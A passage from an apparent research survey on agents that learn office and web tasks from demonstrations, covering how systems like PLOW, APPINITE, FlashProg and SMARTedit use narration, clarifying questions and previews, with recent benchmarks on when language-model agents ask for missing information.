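PLOW was a research system that learned web tasks from a single demonstration, which the user narrated by speaking or typing. *Demonstration of PLOW* (Allen, Chambers and colleagues, 2007) includes a full session in which a user teaches the system to find someone's publications.

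The user first states that goal and opens Google Scholar's advanced search. While typing a name into the author box, the user says "Put the author's name here". Without narration, the recording would also fit a procedure that always searches for the same person. The remark identifies the text as an author's name, and PLOW makes it a parameter.

After running the search, the user selects the results and calls them a list. PLOW splits the selection into separate results and asks the user to check them. The user highlights one title and says what it is, and PLOW looks for the title in every other result. The user tells PLOW that it got this wrong and highlights another title. PLOW then finds the titles again using the new example.

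To get more results in PLOW, the user clicks "Next" and explains why. PLOW asks when to stop, and the user asks for thirty results. Finally, the user suggests a practice run and enters a new author's name, and the procedure works. WebRobot could also learn to go through several pages, but its user had to click "next page" twice before it detected the loop.

PLOW relied on small differences in wording to separate parameters from constants. Allen, Chambers and colleagues (2007), in *PLOW*, give these examples from a lesson on finding hotels:

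| The user's words | PLOW's conclusion | Main clue |
|---|---|---|
| "hotels", in "find hotels near an address" | The result to return | It is what the user wants to find. |
| "an address", in the same sentence | A parameter | "An" suggests that any address will do. |
| "Put hotels here", while typing "hotels" | A constant | The words match the typed text. |
| "Put the zip code here" | Part of the address already given | Addresses have zip codes. |

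Narration can also reveal a condition that the user checks without clicking anything. The clerk might say, "This is under the limit, so I don't need an itemised receipt". Allen and colleagues note that users often mention such conditions as they go.

Independent evaluators tested PLOW and three other task-learning systems with 16 people. For tasks the developers had prepared for, PLOW's procedures scored an average of 2.82 out of 4. The participants then had a working day to teach any of ten new tasks with whichever systems they liked. They produced 55 procedures, 30 of them with PLOW, and PLOW's averaged 2.2 out of 4, the highest of the four systems. *Going beyond PBD* (Jung, Allen and colleagues) reports that PLOW scored 3.27 in a further evaluation in 2007.

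The evaluators ran the procedures with new input values, so these scores measure generalization. But the tasks were templates that marked the inputs, such as a project and two dates, and so showed participants what should vary. The four systems also differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of narration. And 55 procedures is only about three per person for a full day's work. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that PLOW's popularity doesn't mean people found it easy to use.

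Manshadi, Gildea and Allen (2013) made a more direct comparison in programming by example. Their text-editing system found the correct program much more often and much faster when users added a description in ordinary English to their sample inputs and outputs.

### Explaining why you chose something

Sugilite, a system for Android phones from Carnegie Mellon University, also uses speech to find parameters. *Demonstration + Natural Language* (Li, Mitchell and Myers, 2021) describes a user who says "order a cup of iced cappuccino" and then demonstrates the order. Sugilite matches "iced cappuccino" to the menu item the user tapped, makes the drink a parameter, and treats the other drinks on the menu as possible values.

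PLOW applied the opposite rule to a similar match, treating "hotels" as a constant when the user said the word while typing it. Both rules make sense, because people name the variable part of a task when they request it and read out fixed text when they describe what they are typing. But a clerk who doesn't know the rule could say "Travel" at the wrong moment and turn a parameter into a constant.

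APPINITE, an extension of Sugilite, asks about an ambiguous choice as the user makes it. In an example from *APPINITE* (Li, Labutov and colleagues, 2018), a user taps Charlie Palmer Steak in a restaurant app. The user might want that restaurant in particular, the second one in the list, or the cheapest steakhouse. APPINITE holds back the tap so that the list stays on the screen, and asks the user to explain the choice. If the explanation fits two restaurants, APPINITE highlights both and asks what else distinguishes the right one. When only the tapped restaurant fits, APPINITE saves the description and lets the tap go through.

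If the inbox also held an older message from Ana, "the email from Ana" would match two rows, and the clerk would have to add "the latest". But "the latest email" matches only one row, so APPINITE would accept it without another question, even if the clerk had Ana in mind and spoke carelessly.

The researchers first checked whether ordinary people could give useful explanations. They asked 45 online workers to perform four tasks each on a simulated phone and describe their intentions, then discarded 32% of the responses as irrelevant or careless. Of the remaining descriptions, 88% would have helped a system generalize, compared with 100% for a second group that also received detailed instructions and examples. However, even the first group had been told to narrate in a way that would still help if the app's data changed, so a clerk without that instruction might explain less.

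Six people then used APPINITE in 20 situations each. In 106 of the 120 cases, it produced the intended data description on the first try. The experimenter had pointed to the feature that each person should mention, so the result shows how well APPINITE interpreted explanations, not how often people give the right one.

PUMICE, a later member of the Sugilite family, lets users explain conditions. In the main example in *PUMICE* (Li, Radensky and colleagues, 2019), a user says "If it's hot, order a cup of Iced Cappuccino". PUMICE asks how to tell whether it's hot, and the user answers that the temperature must be above 85 degrees Fahrenheit. PUMICE then asks where to find the temperature, and the user opens a weather app and points to the reading. After the user demonstrates the coffee order, PUMICE asks what to do if it isn't hot. The user can answer "Order a cup of Hot Latte" without another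 demonstration, because PUMICE has already read the drinks menu.

These questions address gaps that the researchers had found in an earlier study with 58 people. Among participants who gave instructions without seeing an app, 33% used vague conditions such as "if it is daytime". Only 9% did so when they could see a screenshot with the relevant information. This favors narrating during a recording, when the clerk can see the amount and the receipt. But in 18% of the descriptions, people didn't say what should happen when the condition was false, although the task called for it.

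Ten people later used PUMICE to create four automations each. All of them succeeded, and each person took 19 to 25 minutes in total. They had a tutorial and could keep trying until the automation worked. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the conversation helped.

### The advice from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI advises users to tell Codex their goal and which inputs might vary before they start recording. Afterwards, they should add "hidden preferences" such as naming conventions, default values and decision points. Anthropic suggests that users talk during the recording, particularly about why they skip a step or how they choose between two options.

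The two kinds of advice narrow the clerk's candidates in different ways:

| What the clerk says | What it establishes | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| "The category changes from claim to claim." | The category isn't always "Travel". | 36 |
| "I'm opening the latest one from Ana because she sends the receipts." | The email is the latest from Ana. | 18 |
| "This is from a train company, so it's Travel." | The category depends on the merchant. | 18 |
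| "This goes to Lee, who is Ana's manager." | The approver is the employee's manager. | 27 |
| All four | Everything except the attachment | 3 |

The first remark follows OpenAI's advice about inputs. From it, the agent learns that the category is a parameter but not how to choose its value, so the rule "same as the last claim" would still fit. The clerk also might not think of the email as an input. The other remarks follow Anthropic's advice and give the rule behind each choice, but a clerk who sees only one attachment has no reason to explain why it was the right one.

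Speaking during the task takes little extra time, and the relevant details are on the screen. But Anthropic doesn't keep the audio, so a spoken reason affects later runs only if Claude writes it into the skill. OpenAI asks the clerk to anticipate future cases, which is harder, but a list of inputs is easy to compare with the draft. Neither company's instructions include a test of how much the advice helps.

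### Choosing a useful second example

A second demonstration rules out a candidate only if that candidate would have led to different actions from those shown. Ben's restaurant receipt, for example, left 12 of the 54 candidates.

A better second example would leave only one of the 54 candidates. Suppose Ana's email is below a newer, unread message from Omar and contains a photo followed by a PDF. Her receipt is from a restaurant, and she now reports to Kim. The clerk opens Ana's email, downloads the PDF, picks "Meals" and sends the claim to Kim. Only the candidate that uses Ana's latest email, the PDF, the merchant's category and the employee's manager would take all four actions.

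People seldom choose examples this well. The APPINITE paper by Li and colleagues cites earlier studies in which untrained users struggled to provide examples that differed in useful ways. A clerk who knew the competing interpretations well enough to design the example above could simply state the correct ones.

Gamut, a tool for building video games by demonstration, let users point out what mattered in an example. McDaniel calls this a hint in *Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work*. For example, a user draws an arrow to represent a spaceship's speed and direction. The user then moves the ship to the arrow's tip and highlights the arrow, so that Gamut looks for a rule connecting the two. Another system, Cima, also let users mark something as irrelevant.

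If the clerk could highlight Ana's name while opening her email, the agent would know that the sender mattered. That would leave 18 candidates, the same number that the spoken explanation left. But hints still depend on the user's understanding, and McDaniel points out that a system can't learn how a behavior works from a user who doesn't know.

Myers and McDaniel also describe two buttons in Gamut for correcting a game while it ran. The user pressed "Do Something" when the game should have reacted but didn't, and then demonstrated the missing reaction. The user pressed "Stop That" when an object did something wrong, which gave Gamut a negative example.

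People find it hard to come up with negative examples on their own because they have to imagine a mistake the system hasn't made yet, then find a way to demonstrate avoiding it. "Stop That" removes this difficulty because the mistake is already on the screen. Stopping the agent as it opened the caterer's invoice would rule out 36 candidates and leave 18. But the clerk would have to be watching and react before the agent pressed "Send".

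### Assuming that the user chose the example to teach

A system can learn more from an example if it assumes the user picked it to be informative. This is called pragmatic inference, and people do it all the time. If a colleague says some of the receipts have arrived, you conclude that others haven't, because otherwise the colleague would have said "all".

Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, express the idea in three steps. Let h be a candidate and e an example. If all candidates and examples are equally likely at the start:

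L₀(h | e) ∝ 1 if h fits e, and 0 otherwise

S₁(e | h) ∝ L₀(h | e)

L₁(h | e) ∝ S₁(e | h)

L₀ is a literal learner that assigns equal probability to every candidate that fits the examples. S₁ is a helpful teacher who prefers examples that would lead L₀ to the right candidate. L₁ is a pragmatic learner that assumes its examples come from a teacher like S₁.

Suppose the clerk wants the agent to file either only Ana's receipts or everyone's. The clerk can demonstrate with a receipt from Ana or one from Ben, and chooses Ana's.

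| | Ana only | Anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Literal learner's belief after seeing Ana's receipt | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that a helpful teacher would show Ana's receipt | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pragmatic learner's belief after seeing Ana's receipt | 3/4 | 1/4 |

If the rule is "anyone", the literal learner infers it with probability 1/2 from Ana's receipt and with certainty from Ben's. The teacher therefore shows Ben's receipt twice as often as Ana's, so the probability of showing Ana's is 1/3. Seeing Ana's receipt suggests that the rule is "Ana only", although no demonstration has ruled out "anyone".

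For realistic languages, there are too many programs and examples to calculate this exactly. Vaduguru and colleagues instead trained one neural network to propose examples and another to guess the program. They repeatedly selected the examples that best distinguished the intended program from other likely programs, and trained both networks on them.

Eleven people tested the models on 340 regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. For each target pattern, the participant gave a model up to ten examples, one at a time, and saw its best guess after each. The pragmatic model found the target in 66.1% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a model trained on randomly chosen examples. A third model, trained further on examples that people had written for 400 patterns, reached 58.7%.

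These participants knew the target and were trying to communicate it, as the method assumes. But the clerk probably recorded whichever claim was due that day. If nine out of ten receipts come from Ana, an ordinary recording would show one of hers 90% of the time under the "anyone" rule and every time under the "Ana only" rule. The probability of "Ana only" should then be 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. A pragmatic learner would put it at 75%, because it would treat a routine claim as a deliberately chosen example.

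McDaniel distinguishes systems that watch people work from systems that people deliberately give examples to. The 2026 recorders have features of both, because the clerk chooses to record but performs an ordinary task, and OpenAI recommends realistic inputs. The pragmatic assumption is more plausible when the clerk records a second demonstration because the first skill made a mistake. The clerk has then probably chosen an example that shows what went wrong.

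### What it takes to correct a mistake

Sheepdog, an IBM system, learned technical support procedures from recordings of experts, such as how to fix a laptop's network settings. If the result was wrong, according to Lau, the only way to fix it was to make another recording and retrain the system on all the recordings. With such a system, the clerk would have to wait for another inbox like the caterer's, or stage one, and record the whole claim again, and the new recording might still fit the wrong procedure.

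A faulty demonstration needs a different kind of correction. In SMARTedit, one mistaken example could force the user to start over. CHINLE, which Chen and Weld presented in 2008, let users see what the system was learning and fix mistakes during training. If the clerk opened the wrong message in a third demonstration, removing that example would restore the 12 candidates that fitted the first two. The clerk would have to identify the bad example but wouldn't need to know how to express the right rule.

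Lau reports that SMARTedit's users wanted to change the learned steps directly, without giving more examples. CoScripter allowed this by storing its scripts as text, and the 2026 skills do the same. The clerk can change "open the latest email" to "open the latest email from Ana" in a few seconds, without needing a suitable inbox for another demonstration. In Anthropic's editor, the clerk can also highlight a line and tell Claude what to change. This is easier than finding the right wording, but Claude then has to interpret the request.

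To edit a skill, the clerk must find the faulty line and recognize what is wrong with it. Other parts may need to change too. For example, a skill that now opens only Ana's emails could still have a description with instructions for the agent to use it for any expense.

Some users want to edit a procedure before the system has finished learning it. Adept, a system for non-programmers, originally made people complete a demonstration before they could edit. Gervasio, Haines and colleagues (2011) report in *How to Serve Soup* that users wanted more feedback during learning, so the team redesigned Adept to let them alternate between demonstrating and editing. The new design also kept several alternative procedures and applied each edit across them.

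With a single written skill, an edit fixes only the mistake the clerk has found. If the clerk corrects the email but leaves "send the claim to Lee", the next claim will still go to Lee after Ana moves to Kim's team. A second demonstration with a different manager could have corrected that line before the clerk thought to check it.

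## When should the system ask a question, and which one?

The clerk can correct a mistake only after noticing it. An agent that kept several candidate procedures could ask about them before making a mistake. But each question takes the clerk's time, and the answer to a poorly chosen one may not rule out any candidates.

### Asking about a case instead of a rule

The agent could show the clerk two data descriptions, "the latest email" and "the latest email from Ana", and ask which is right. To answer well, the clerk would have to imagine inboxes in which the two descriptions pick different messages. The agent can do that work by finding a distinguishing input, which is a case x on which two candidates h₁ and h₂ give different results:

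h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)

The agent then asks which result is right. It might find a morning in May when a hotel's invoice arrived just after a receipt from Ana, and ask, "If you had filed a claim then, which of these two messages would you have opened?" If the clerk picks Ana's, the agent can discard the rule "the latest email". The clerk can answer without knowing that the agent was considering two rules.

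Mayer and colleagues trace the idea to a 2010 system by Jha and colleagues. It found two programs that fit the user's examples and an input on which their outputs differed, then asked the user which output was right. Any answer rules out at least one of the programs. The user also needs a way to answer "neither", because both may be wrong.

The system can invent the input it asks about or look for one in the user's own data. An invented inbox can separate any two candidates that ever behave differently, but it may describe a situation that would never arise. Real data avoids this problem but may not contain a suitable case. For example, old mail shows when each message arrived but usually not which messages were still unread on a given morning, so it can't easily separate "latest" from "latest unread". And if Ana has always reported to Lee, no past claim shows whether a new manager should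 take over approving her claims, so the agent would have to ask about a hypothetical claim.

### When a question is worth its cost

A question is worth asking if the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

L₀ − L₁ > c

L₀ is the expected loss if the agent acts now, L₁ is the expected loss after it hears the answer, averaged over the possible answers, and c is the penalty for asking.

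Suppose the agent considers three descriptions of the email. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to "latest from Ana", 0.3 to "latest" and 0.1 to "latest unread". In the next inbox, each description matches a different message. If the agent files the wrong one, the clerk loses 20 minutes. Answering a question takes the clerk 1 minute.

If the agent doesn't ask, it acts on "latest from Ana" and is wrong with probability 0.4, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8 minutes.

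The agent could instead ask, "Do you mean the latest email from Ana?" If the clerk answers accurately, there is a 60% chance of a "yes", and the agent then files the right message. After a "no", it switches to "latest", which is wrong only if the clerk meant "latest unread". That has a probability of 0.1, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes, and the minute spent on the question brings the total to 3. Asking a second question after a "no" would lower the expected total to 1.4 minutes.

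If the clerk always says "yes", the agent does what it would have done anyway. The total is then 8 + 1 = 9 minutes, which is worse than not asking. The designers who used Peridot behaved much like this clerk, accepting nearly every guess.

Most people fall in between. Let q be the probability that the clerk says "yes" when the agent's guess is wrong. The total is then 3 + 6q minutes, so asking is better than acting when q is below 5/6. By this measure, even a fairly careless clerk is worth asking. But the calculation leaves out the risk that, after a careless "yes", the agent may treat its guess as settled and never raise it again.

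The number of future runs also affects whether to ask. If the three descriptions pick different messages in only one month out of ten, the expected loss per run is 0.8 minutes without the question and 0.2 with an accurate answer. The question saves 0.6 minutes per run, which is too little to justify asking for a single claim. But the skill can store the answer, so by the second month the savings make up for the time the question took. This favors asking when the agent writes the skill rather than waiting for a replay.

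*ADEPTS*, a set of design principles from Meta (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), proposes the simpler rule that an agent should clarify "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome". Taken literally, this would have the agent ask even when it is 99% sure. With the clerk's figures, that question would take 1 minute to prevent an expected loss of 0.2 minutes. If a wrong claim wasted 200 minutes, the same question would be worth asking. D'Oro and colleagues also want agents to use what they know about a user, so that they interrupt a task only when strictly necessary.

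### How FlashProg asks

Mayer and colleagues used distinguishing inputs in FlashProg, a tool for extracting data from text files, spreadsheets and web pages. The user highlights a few items in a document, and FlashProg learns a program that highlights the rest.

FlashProg builds a question by replacing parts of its highest-ranked program with other highly ranked readings, which gives ten alternative programs. It runs them on the user's document and finds the first place where an alternative highlights something different from what the top program highlights. The user then chooses one of the two selections or nothing. In one bibliography, the choice was between "D. Richards" and "C. D. Richards". FlashProg turns the answer into a new positive or negative example and learns again.

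If all ten alternatives are wrong, the user has to highlight the right text by hand. Still, no item in the user study needed more than five rounds of questions, partly because many of the programs that fit the user's examples highlight the same text in the document.

FlashProg also has a program view, which describes the top program in English. Clicking on part of the description opens a list of up to five alternatives, with the number of highlights each would add or remove. With this view, the user has to suspect a problem and go looking for it.

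The researchers tested both features with 29 people, all but one of whom had some programming experience. They extracted data from a list of bank addresses, a page of Amazon search results and a bioinformatics log. Each person did one task with the basic highlighting tool, one with the program view added and one with the questions added. The pairing of task and tool varied between groups.

People made fewer errors with the questions than with the basic tool (p = 0.01, meaning chance alone would produce such a result about 1% of the time). They also made fewer with the program view, but this result is less certain (p = 0.06). The two features didn't differ significantly, and neither significantly changed how long the tasks took.

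When the questions were available, 93% of participants used them, while only 45% used the program view. Of the 13 people who opened the program view, 9 didn't report using its lists of alternatives. Mayer and colleagues suggest that the program view may have reduced errors just by making people look at the screen for longer.

The researchers counted errors only at 31 places across the documents, chosen because they needed attention. This kept one repeated mistake from dominating the count, but also focused the test on the kind of ambiguity that the questions address. More than 50 other people left the study before finishing the last task. Their completed tasks counted towards the error comparison, but their opinions are missing from the ratings, which may make the tool look easier to use than it was.

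Participants who made more errors were slightly less confident in their results, even though they weren't told about the errors. The correlation was weak (−0.25, p = 0.07), so a system couldn't safely stop asking just because the user seemed confident. The questions didn't significantly increase participants' trust in running the program on other files. That caution is reasonable, because the questions had tested the program only on the current document, and a recorded procedure has to work on future data.

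### Choosing the question that splits the candidates best

When many candidates remain, some questions eliminate far more of them than others. If every candidate implies one definite answer, the expected information from a question is

I = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a), over every possible answer a

P(a) is the total probability of the candidates that imply answer a. For a yes-or-no question, the maximum is 1 bit, when the two answers are equally likely.

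The clerk's first recording left 54 candidates. If they are all equally likely, asking whether claims always go to Lee or to the employee's manager leaves 27 either way and gives 1 bit of information. Asking which of the three email descriptions is right leaves 18 and gives 1.58 bits. Showing the clerk one complete procedure and asking whether it is right gives only 0.13 bits on average, because a "no" would leave 53 candidates. Four questions, one for each choice, would identify the right candidate.

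Information and loss are different measures, as the earlier example with three descriptions shows:

| Question | Information | Total cost if answers are accurate | Total cost if the clerk always says "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| "Do you mean the latest from Ana?" | 0.97 bits | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| "Do you mean the latest?" | 0.88 bits | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
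| "Do you mean the latest unread?" | 0.47 bits | 7 minutes | 19 minutes |

Asking about "latest from Ana" gives more information than asking about "latest", but both questions save the same amount of time if the clerk answers accurately. They save different amounts if the clerk answers carelessly. A yes-or-no question then does the least harm if it proposes what the agent would have done anyway.

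A language model doesn't have a list of 54 candidates, so it has to generate some. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, describe a method for doing this:

1. The model writes a varied sample of solutions that fit what the user has said.
2. It writes several possible questions.
3. For each question, it works out the answer that each solution implies.
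4. It asks the question with the highest expected information minus cost.
5. It adds the answer to the task and repeats the process.

In a guessing game about animals, choosing among five questions by comparing them against 20 sampled animals worked better than letting the model choose a question directly. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, so it may be smaller still for current models.

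In the same game, the method worked much better when it treated the sampled animals as equally likely than when it used the model's own probabilities. This is a problem for the value calculation, which relies on accurate probabilities, such as the 0.6 for "latest from Ana". If the model is wrongly certain, the calculation will show no benefit from asking.

Kobalczyk and colleagues also tested the method on programming tasks, where a question could be a distinguishing input for which the user supplies the correct output. The computer could run each sampled program on that input to get its exact output. Choosing questions by their expected information again led to more accurate programs after four questions.

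In these experiments, a language model or a correct reference program answered the questions. The researchers acknowledge that people sometimes answer wrongly or don't know the answer, but their method doesn't account for this. They also leave open how to recognize an ambiguous task and when to stop asking.

The method doesn't require the task to start as text. An agent could write twenty skills from the clerk's recording, work out what each would do with last year's mail, and ask about the morning when the skills would split most evenly over what to do. It would have to simulate those runs without pressing "Send", much as WebRobot tested its loops on saved pages.

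### Asking, watching or acting

Another demonstration can be more useful than a question, and sometimes the system should proceed with the task without asking for either. In the original SMARTedit, the user had to decide which to do. One person demonstrated ten examples, although SMARTedit had learned the task after two. Another person stopped after one example and had to click through many wrong predictions.

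Wolfman, Lau and colleagues (2001), in *Mixed Initiative Interfaces for Learning Tasks*, added a component that recommends what to do next. It chooses among six options:

- The user demonstrates a complete example.
- The user demonstrates a single step.
- SMARTedit proposes the next step, and the user accepts it or asks for another.
- SMARTedit finishes the current example, pausing briefly at each step so that the user can object.
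- SMARTedit keeps working without pauses until its confidence in a step falls below 99.9%.
- SMARTedit jumps to an example that its candidates disagree about and asks the user to demonstrate it.

The last option uses a distinguishing input from the user's own document, but the user answers by doing the task.

The component scores each option as a weighted sum of five measures. Three concern the user's effort: how much input the option needs, how abruptly it changes what the user is doing, and how likely the user is to have to correct a mistake. The other two are the amount of work the option completes and the information it provides, which is calculated with the formula above. For instance, after the user had deleted one comment from a web page, SMARTedit recommended recording another step because its next prediction was likely to be wrong.

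People differ in how much interruption they will accept, so the component adjusts the weights when the user picks a different option or presses a button marked "Bad choice". Wolfman and colleagues tested this learning only on simulated users, whose preferences they had designed to fit the weighted sum.

SMARTedit's designers hadn't yet run a formal user study. In informal feedback, some people appreciated the guidance, while others resented SMARTedit taking control. One user trained the original version on two examples, let it run, and didn't notice when it made a mistake on an irregular example. When he repeated the task with the new component, it correctly recommended that he demonstrate the irregular example. He didn't notice that the recommendation had changed and told SMARTedit to run. The designers then made the recommendations more prominent.

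### Feedback on part of a program

A user who sees a wrong program may know which part is wrong but struggle to think of an example that shows it. Peleg and colleagues studied this problem with a tool that writes short programs from examples. In one task, the program had to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a text. The sample text happened to end with that pair, so the tool proposed a program that took the last two letters.

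If the developer could only give examples, they would have to invent a text whose most common pair was in a different place. Peleg and colleagues let the developer select the faulty operation and ban it from all later programs. The developer could also require an operation, or fix the beginning of the program and leave the rest open.

Examples provably can't always rule out an operation the user doesn't want, because two programs that give the same output for every input fit exactly the same examples. If a correct program can include a useless step, such as reversing a list and then reversing it back, no set of examples will rule out that step.

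The researchers compared the two kinds of feedback in a study with 32 developers. One group could give only examples, another could give only feedback on parts, and the third could give both. The table shows medians for each task, and the bottom row counts how many of the programs accepted by developers worked.

| | Examples | Feedback on parts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting how often each number occurs | 2 rounds of 132 seconds | 8 rounds of 60 seconds | 7.5 rounds of 96 seconds |
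| Counting lines that contain text | 2 rounds of 168 seconds | 9.5 rounds of 61 seconds | 8 rounds of 66 seconds |
| Finding the most frequent word | 4 rounds of 71 seconds | 15 rounds of 50 seconds | 8 rounds of 54 seconds |
| Working programs, all tasks | 28 of 32 | 18 of 24 | 24 of 29 |

Feedback on parts made each round quicker, but people needed more rounds, and the total time didn't improve. Developers who could give either examples or feedback on parts gave feedback on parts about two-thirds of the time. Those limited to examples complained about unwanted operations that kept coming back, and one said the tool "insists on using take(5) no matter what I do".

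The group that gave only feedback on parts accepted the most wrong programs. The tool showed every group the program's intermediate results on each example, but this group never added examples, so it saw results for only one. Peleg and colleagues think this made it harder to judge whether a program was correct. An example therefore tests the program as well as correcting it.

The clerk could similarly mark "Lee" in the skill as wrong without having to write a better rule. The agent could then ask about that part alone, for example who should approve the claim if Ana changes teams. But like the developers, the clerk would also need to see what the revised skill does with a real claim.

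### Do language-model agents ask when they should?

A language-model agent can ask about anything in ordinary English, so it doesn't need a special mechanism like FlashProg's. In recent tests, though, agents usually didn't ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave each of three models 100 office tasks that were missing some necessary information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions with questions, the first one came on average 43% of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By then, the clerk's agent might already have filled in half the form from the wrong receipt.

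*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) tested newer models on 130 phone tasks, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent has to infer the restaurant from a log of the user's past activity and ask for the time and number of guests, which the log can't show.

The seven agents asked for at most about 44% of the details that only the user knew. Between 60% and 77% of their requests were necessary, and the rest repeated earlier ones or asked for details that were irrelevant or already in the log. Claude Opus 5, which did best, carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right on only 47.7% of the tasks.

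Ning and colleagues then made two of the models look for missing information and ask about it before starting:

| Without and with a question phase | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed as the user wanted | 39.2% → 53.8% | 26.2% → 35.4% |
| Necessary details the agent asked for | 25.7% → 85.0% | 21.2% → 69.0% |
| Requests that were necessary | 60.4% → 42.5% | 70.6% → 60.9% |
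| Messages to the user per task | 0.24 → 1.37 | 0.21 → 0.84 |

More than half of Claude Sonnet 5's requests were now unnecessary, but the extra questions could still save the user time. If a failed task wastes 20 minutes, raising the success rate by 14.6 percentage points saves an average of 2.9 minutes per task. The agent sent 1.13 more messages per task, so the question phase saves time overall if the user answers each message in less than about two and a half minutes. A simulated user answered the questions in this test, and a real one might lose patience.

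When only the user could supply a detail, the agent failed in two main ways. Sometimes it recognized that the detail was missing but guessed anyway. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its reasoning, then decided not to. Other times, the agent didn't notice that there was a choice, as when it booked a round trip for whatever dates the app had already filled in. A rule for deciding whether a question is worth asking can help only if the agent recognizes that there is a choice.

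Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable. They responded to an obvious obstacle more readily than to an ambiguity. The clerk's inbox has no such obstacle, because the agent can open the caterer's invoice as easily as Ana's receipt.

As Ning and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B more of the activity log, it inferred preferences better and asked fewer unnecessary questions, but the share of necessary details it asked for fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. A recorded demonstration might have a similar effect, since it supplies a plausible value for every field.

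An agent can also skip a necessary question and still succeed. *EgoUseBench* (2026) examined successful runs on ambiguous tasks in which agents used first-person video and a web browser to find the item a user meant. Three of the models (Terra, Gemini and Doubao) had 64 successes, and in 55 of them at least two items still fitted the request. The agents had received a clarifying answer in only 3 of those 55. A test that checks only the outcome would give the lucky guesses full credit, just as it would a skill that specifies "the latest email" if the first claim succeeded.

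Agents that ask questions often ask about the wrong thing. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users reworded the original task instructions as their own requests, sometimes leaving out requirements. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had omitted. Average task completion fell from 68.9% with the original instructions to 44.1% with the users' requests. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question wasn't enough to recover the loss. Much of the loss arose because agents often attempted a requirement that the user had stated but got it wrong.

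When the request is very unclear, though, the ability to ask can matter more than general skill. *AmbiBench* (2026) reports that AutoGLM, a phone agent that couldn't ask questions, completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones. A weaker agent that could ask questions did better on the ambiguous tasks.

Training may improve an agent's judgment about when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents according to how valuable a question is. Its agent asked questions about 85.6% of vague instructions. When the test also included clear instructions, the agent judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of cases. Other methods asked at similar rates but judged less accurately, so asking often does not by itself show good judgment.

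### Questions that start from a demonstration

All these tests start from a written request. Agents that learn from recordings have mostly dealt with ambiguity in other ways. The Work2Skill agent that Liao describes goes back to the recording instead of asking the user. *UI-Mate* lets the user revise the workflow it produces from a recording. With *ValiAssist* (2026), an instructor revises the feedback on one student's program, and the system infers which other submissions need the same change and shows the instructor where its rule would apply. Systems related to Sugilite did ask questions during a demonstration, but they relied on older language technology.

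Chen, Case and colleagues (2025) ran the closest recent test with *Dango*, a tool built on GPT-4o-mini for cleaning up data tables. The user edits a table to show what should happen and can add instructions in a chat. The model looks for ambiguities and asks multiple-choice questions, which the user can also answer in their own words. In one example, a user with two tables of survey results deletes the "Gender" column from one of them and moves the "Name" column. Dango asks whether to make the same changes to the other table. The edits alone don't show whether the user wants this, because the user would have started with one table either way.

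In one study, 38 people each did three tasks, using a different version of Dango for each task. Two of the versions differed only in whether Dango asked questions. With questions, people finished in an average of three and a half minutes, 32% faster than without them, and needed 1.43 attempts per task instead of 1.66. 62% succeeded on their first attempt with questions, compared with 51% without. Everyone completed the tasks with both versions, so the questions helped by saving time and effort.

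Most of Dango's questions seem to have been useful. Two of the researchers used it on 24 more tasks and judged 87% and 94% of its questions helpful. They knew the tool well and were assessing their own work, so other users might rate the questions lower. Dango's options included the answer they wanted about three-quarters of the time.

These results don't show how much the questions helped with demonstrations, because participants could also type what they wanted, and most preferred to. With the version that asked questions, 89% found typing a convenient way to express their intent, but only 29% found demonstrating convenient. Many of Dango's questions may therefore have clarified vague typed requests, such as one to remove rows with too many missing values.

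The participants also had all their data in front of them, so they could run the script and check the result immediately. The clerk, by contrast, would answer the agent's questions in June about emails that arrive in July. *Just Like This* (2026), a study of how people use movement to give instructions, proposes that future agents combine demonstrations with questions and previews, but leaves measuring the value of that combination to later studies. For a recorded office task, researchers would have to return a month later and count how many claims the agent filed correctly.

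## What should users see before they approve a learned procedure?

Whether or not the agent asks questions, the clerk has to decide whether to trust the procedure it learned. Approval protects against a misread demonstration only if something on the screen would look wrong to the clerk. Since the 1980s, designers have tried very different ways of making these misreadings visible.

### A question about each inference

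Peridot, the tool for designing menus and buttons, asked the designer to confirm every guess. In an example from Myers, a designer draws a gray rectangle as a button's shadow, then a black rectangle as the button itself. Peridot detects that the two appear to be the same size and 9 pixels apart, and asks whether to keep them that way. Blinking icons point to the two rectangles. The designer can answer yes or no, or answer "almost" and type a different distance.

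When the designer answered yes, Peridot redrew the objects immediately, so the designer could see the effect and undo it. Defining how an object should respond to the mouse took about eight questions, each with a one-letter answer. Ten people tested Peridot for about two hours each, and Myers reports that users thought the automatic alignment was worth the time they spent answering.

Myers and McDaniel later described the questions as a problem because people tended to answer yes to every one, apparently assuming that the computer knew what it was doing. Peridot's first guess about how objects should line up was right about 80% of the time, which may have encouraged the habit. But if each guess has an independent 80% chance of being right, someone who accepts ten in a row has only an 11% chance of getting ten correct rules. Peridot also gave designers no readable version of the finished program,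 so they couldn't look for bad rules afterwards.

The redrawn picture could reveal a rule that spoiled the current drawing, but not one that would fail only on a different drawing. The clerk would have the same difficulty if the agent asked "Should I open the latest email?", because Ana's email was the latest and "yes" would sound right.

### Highlighting the next action

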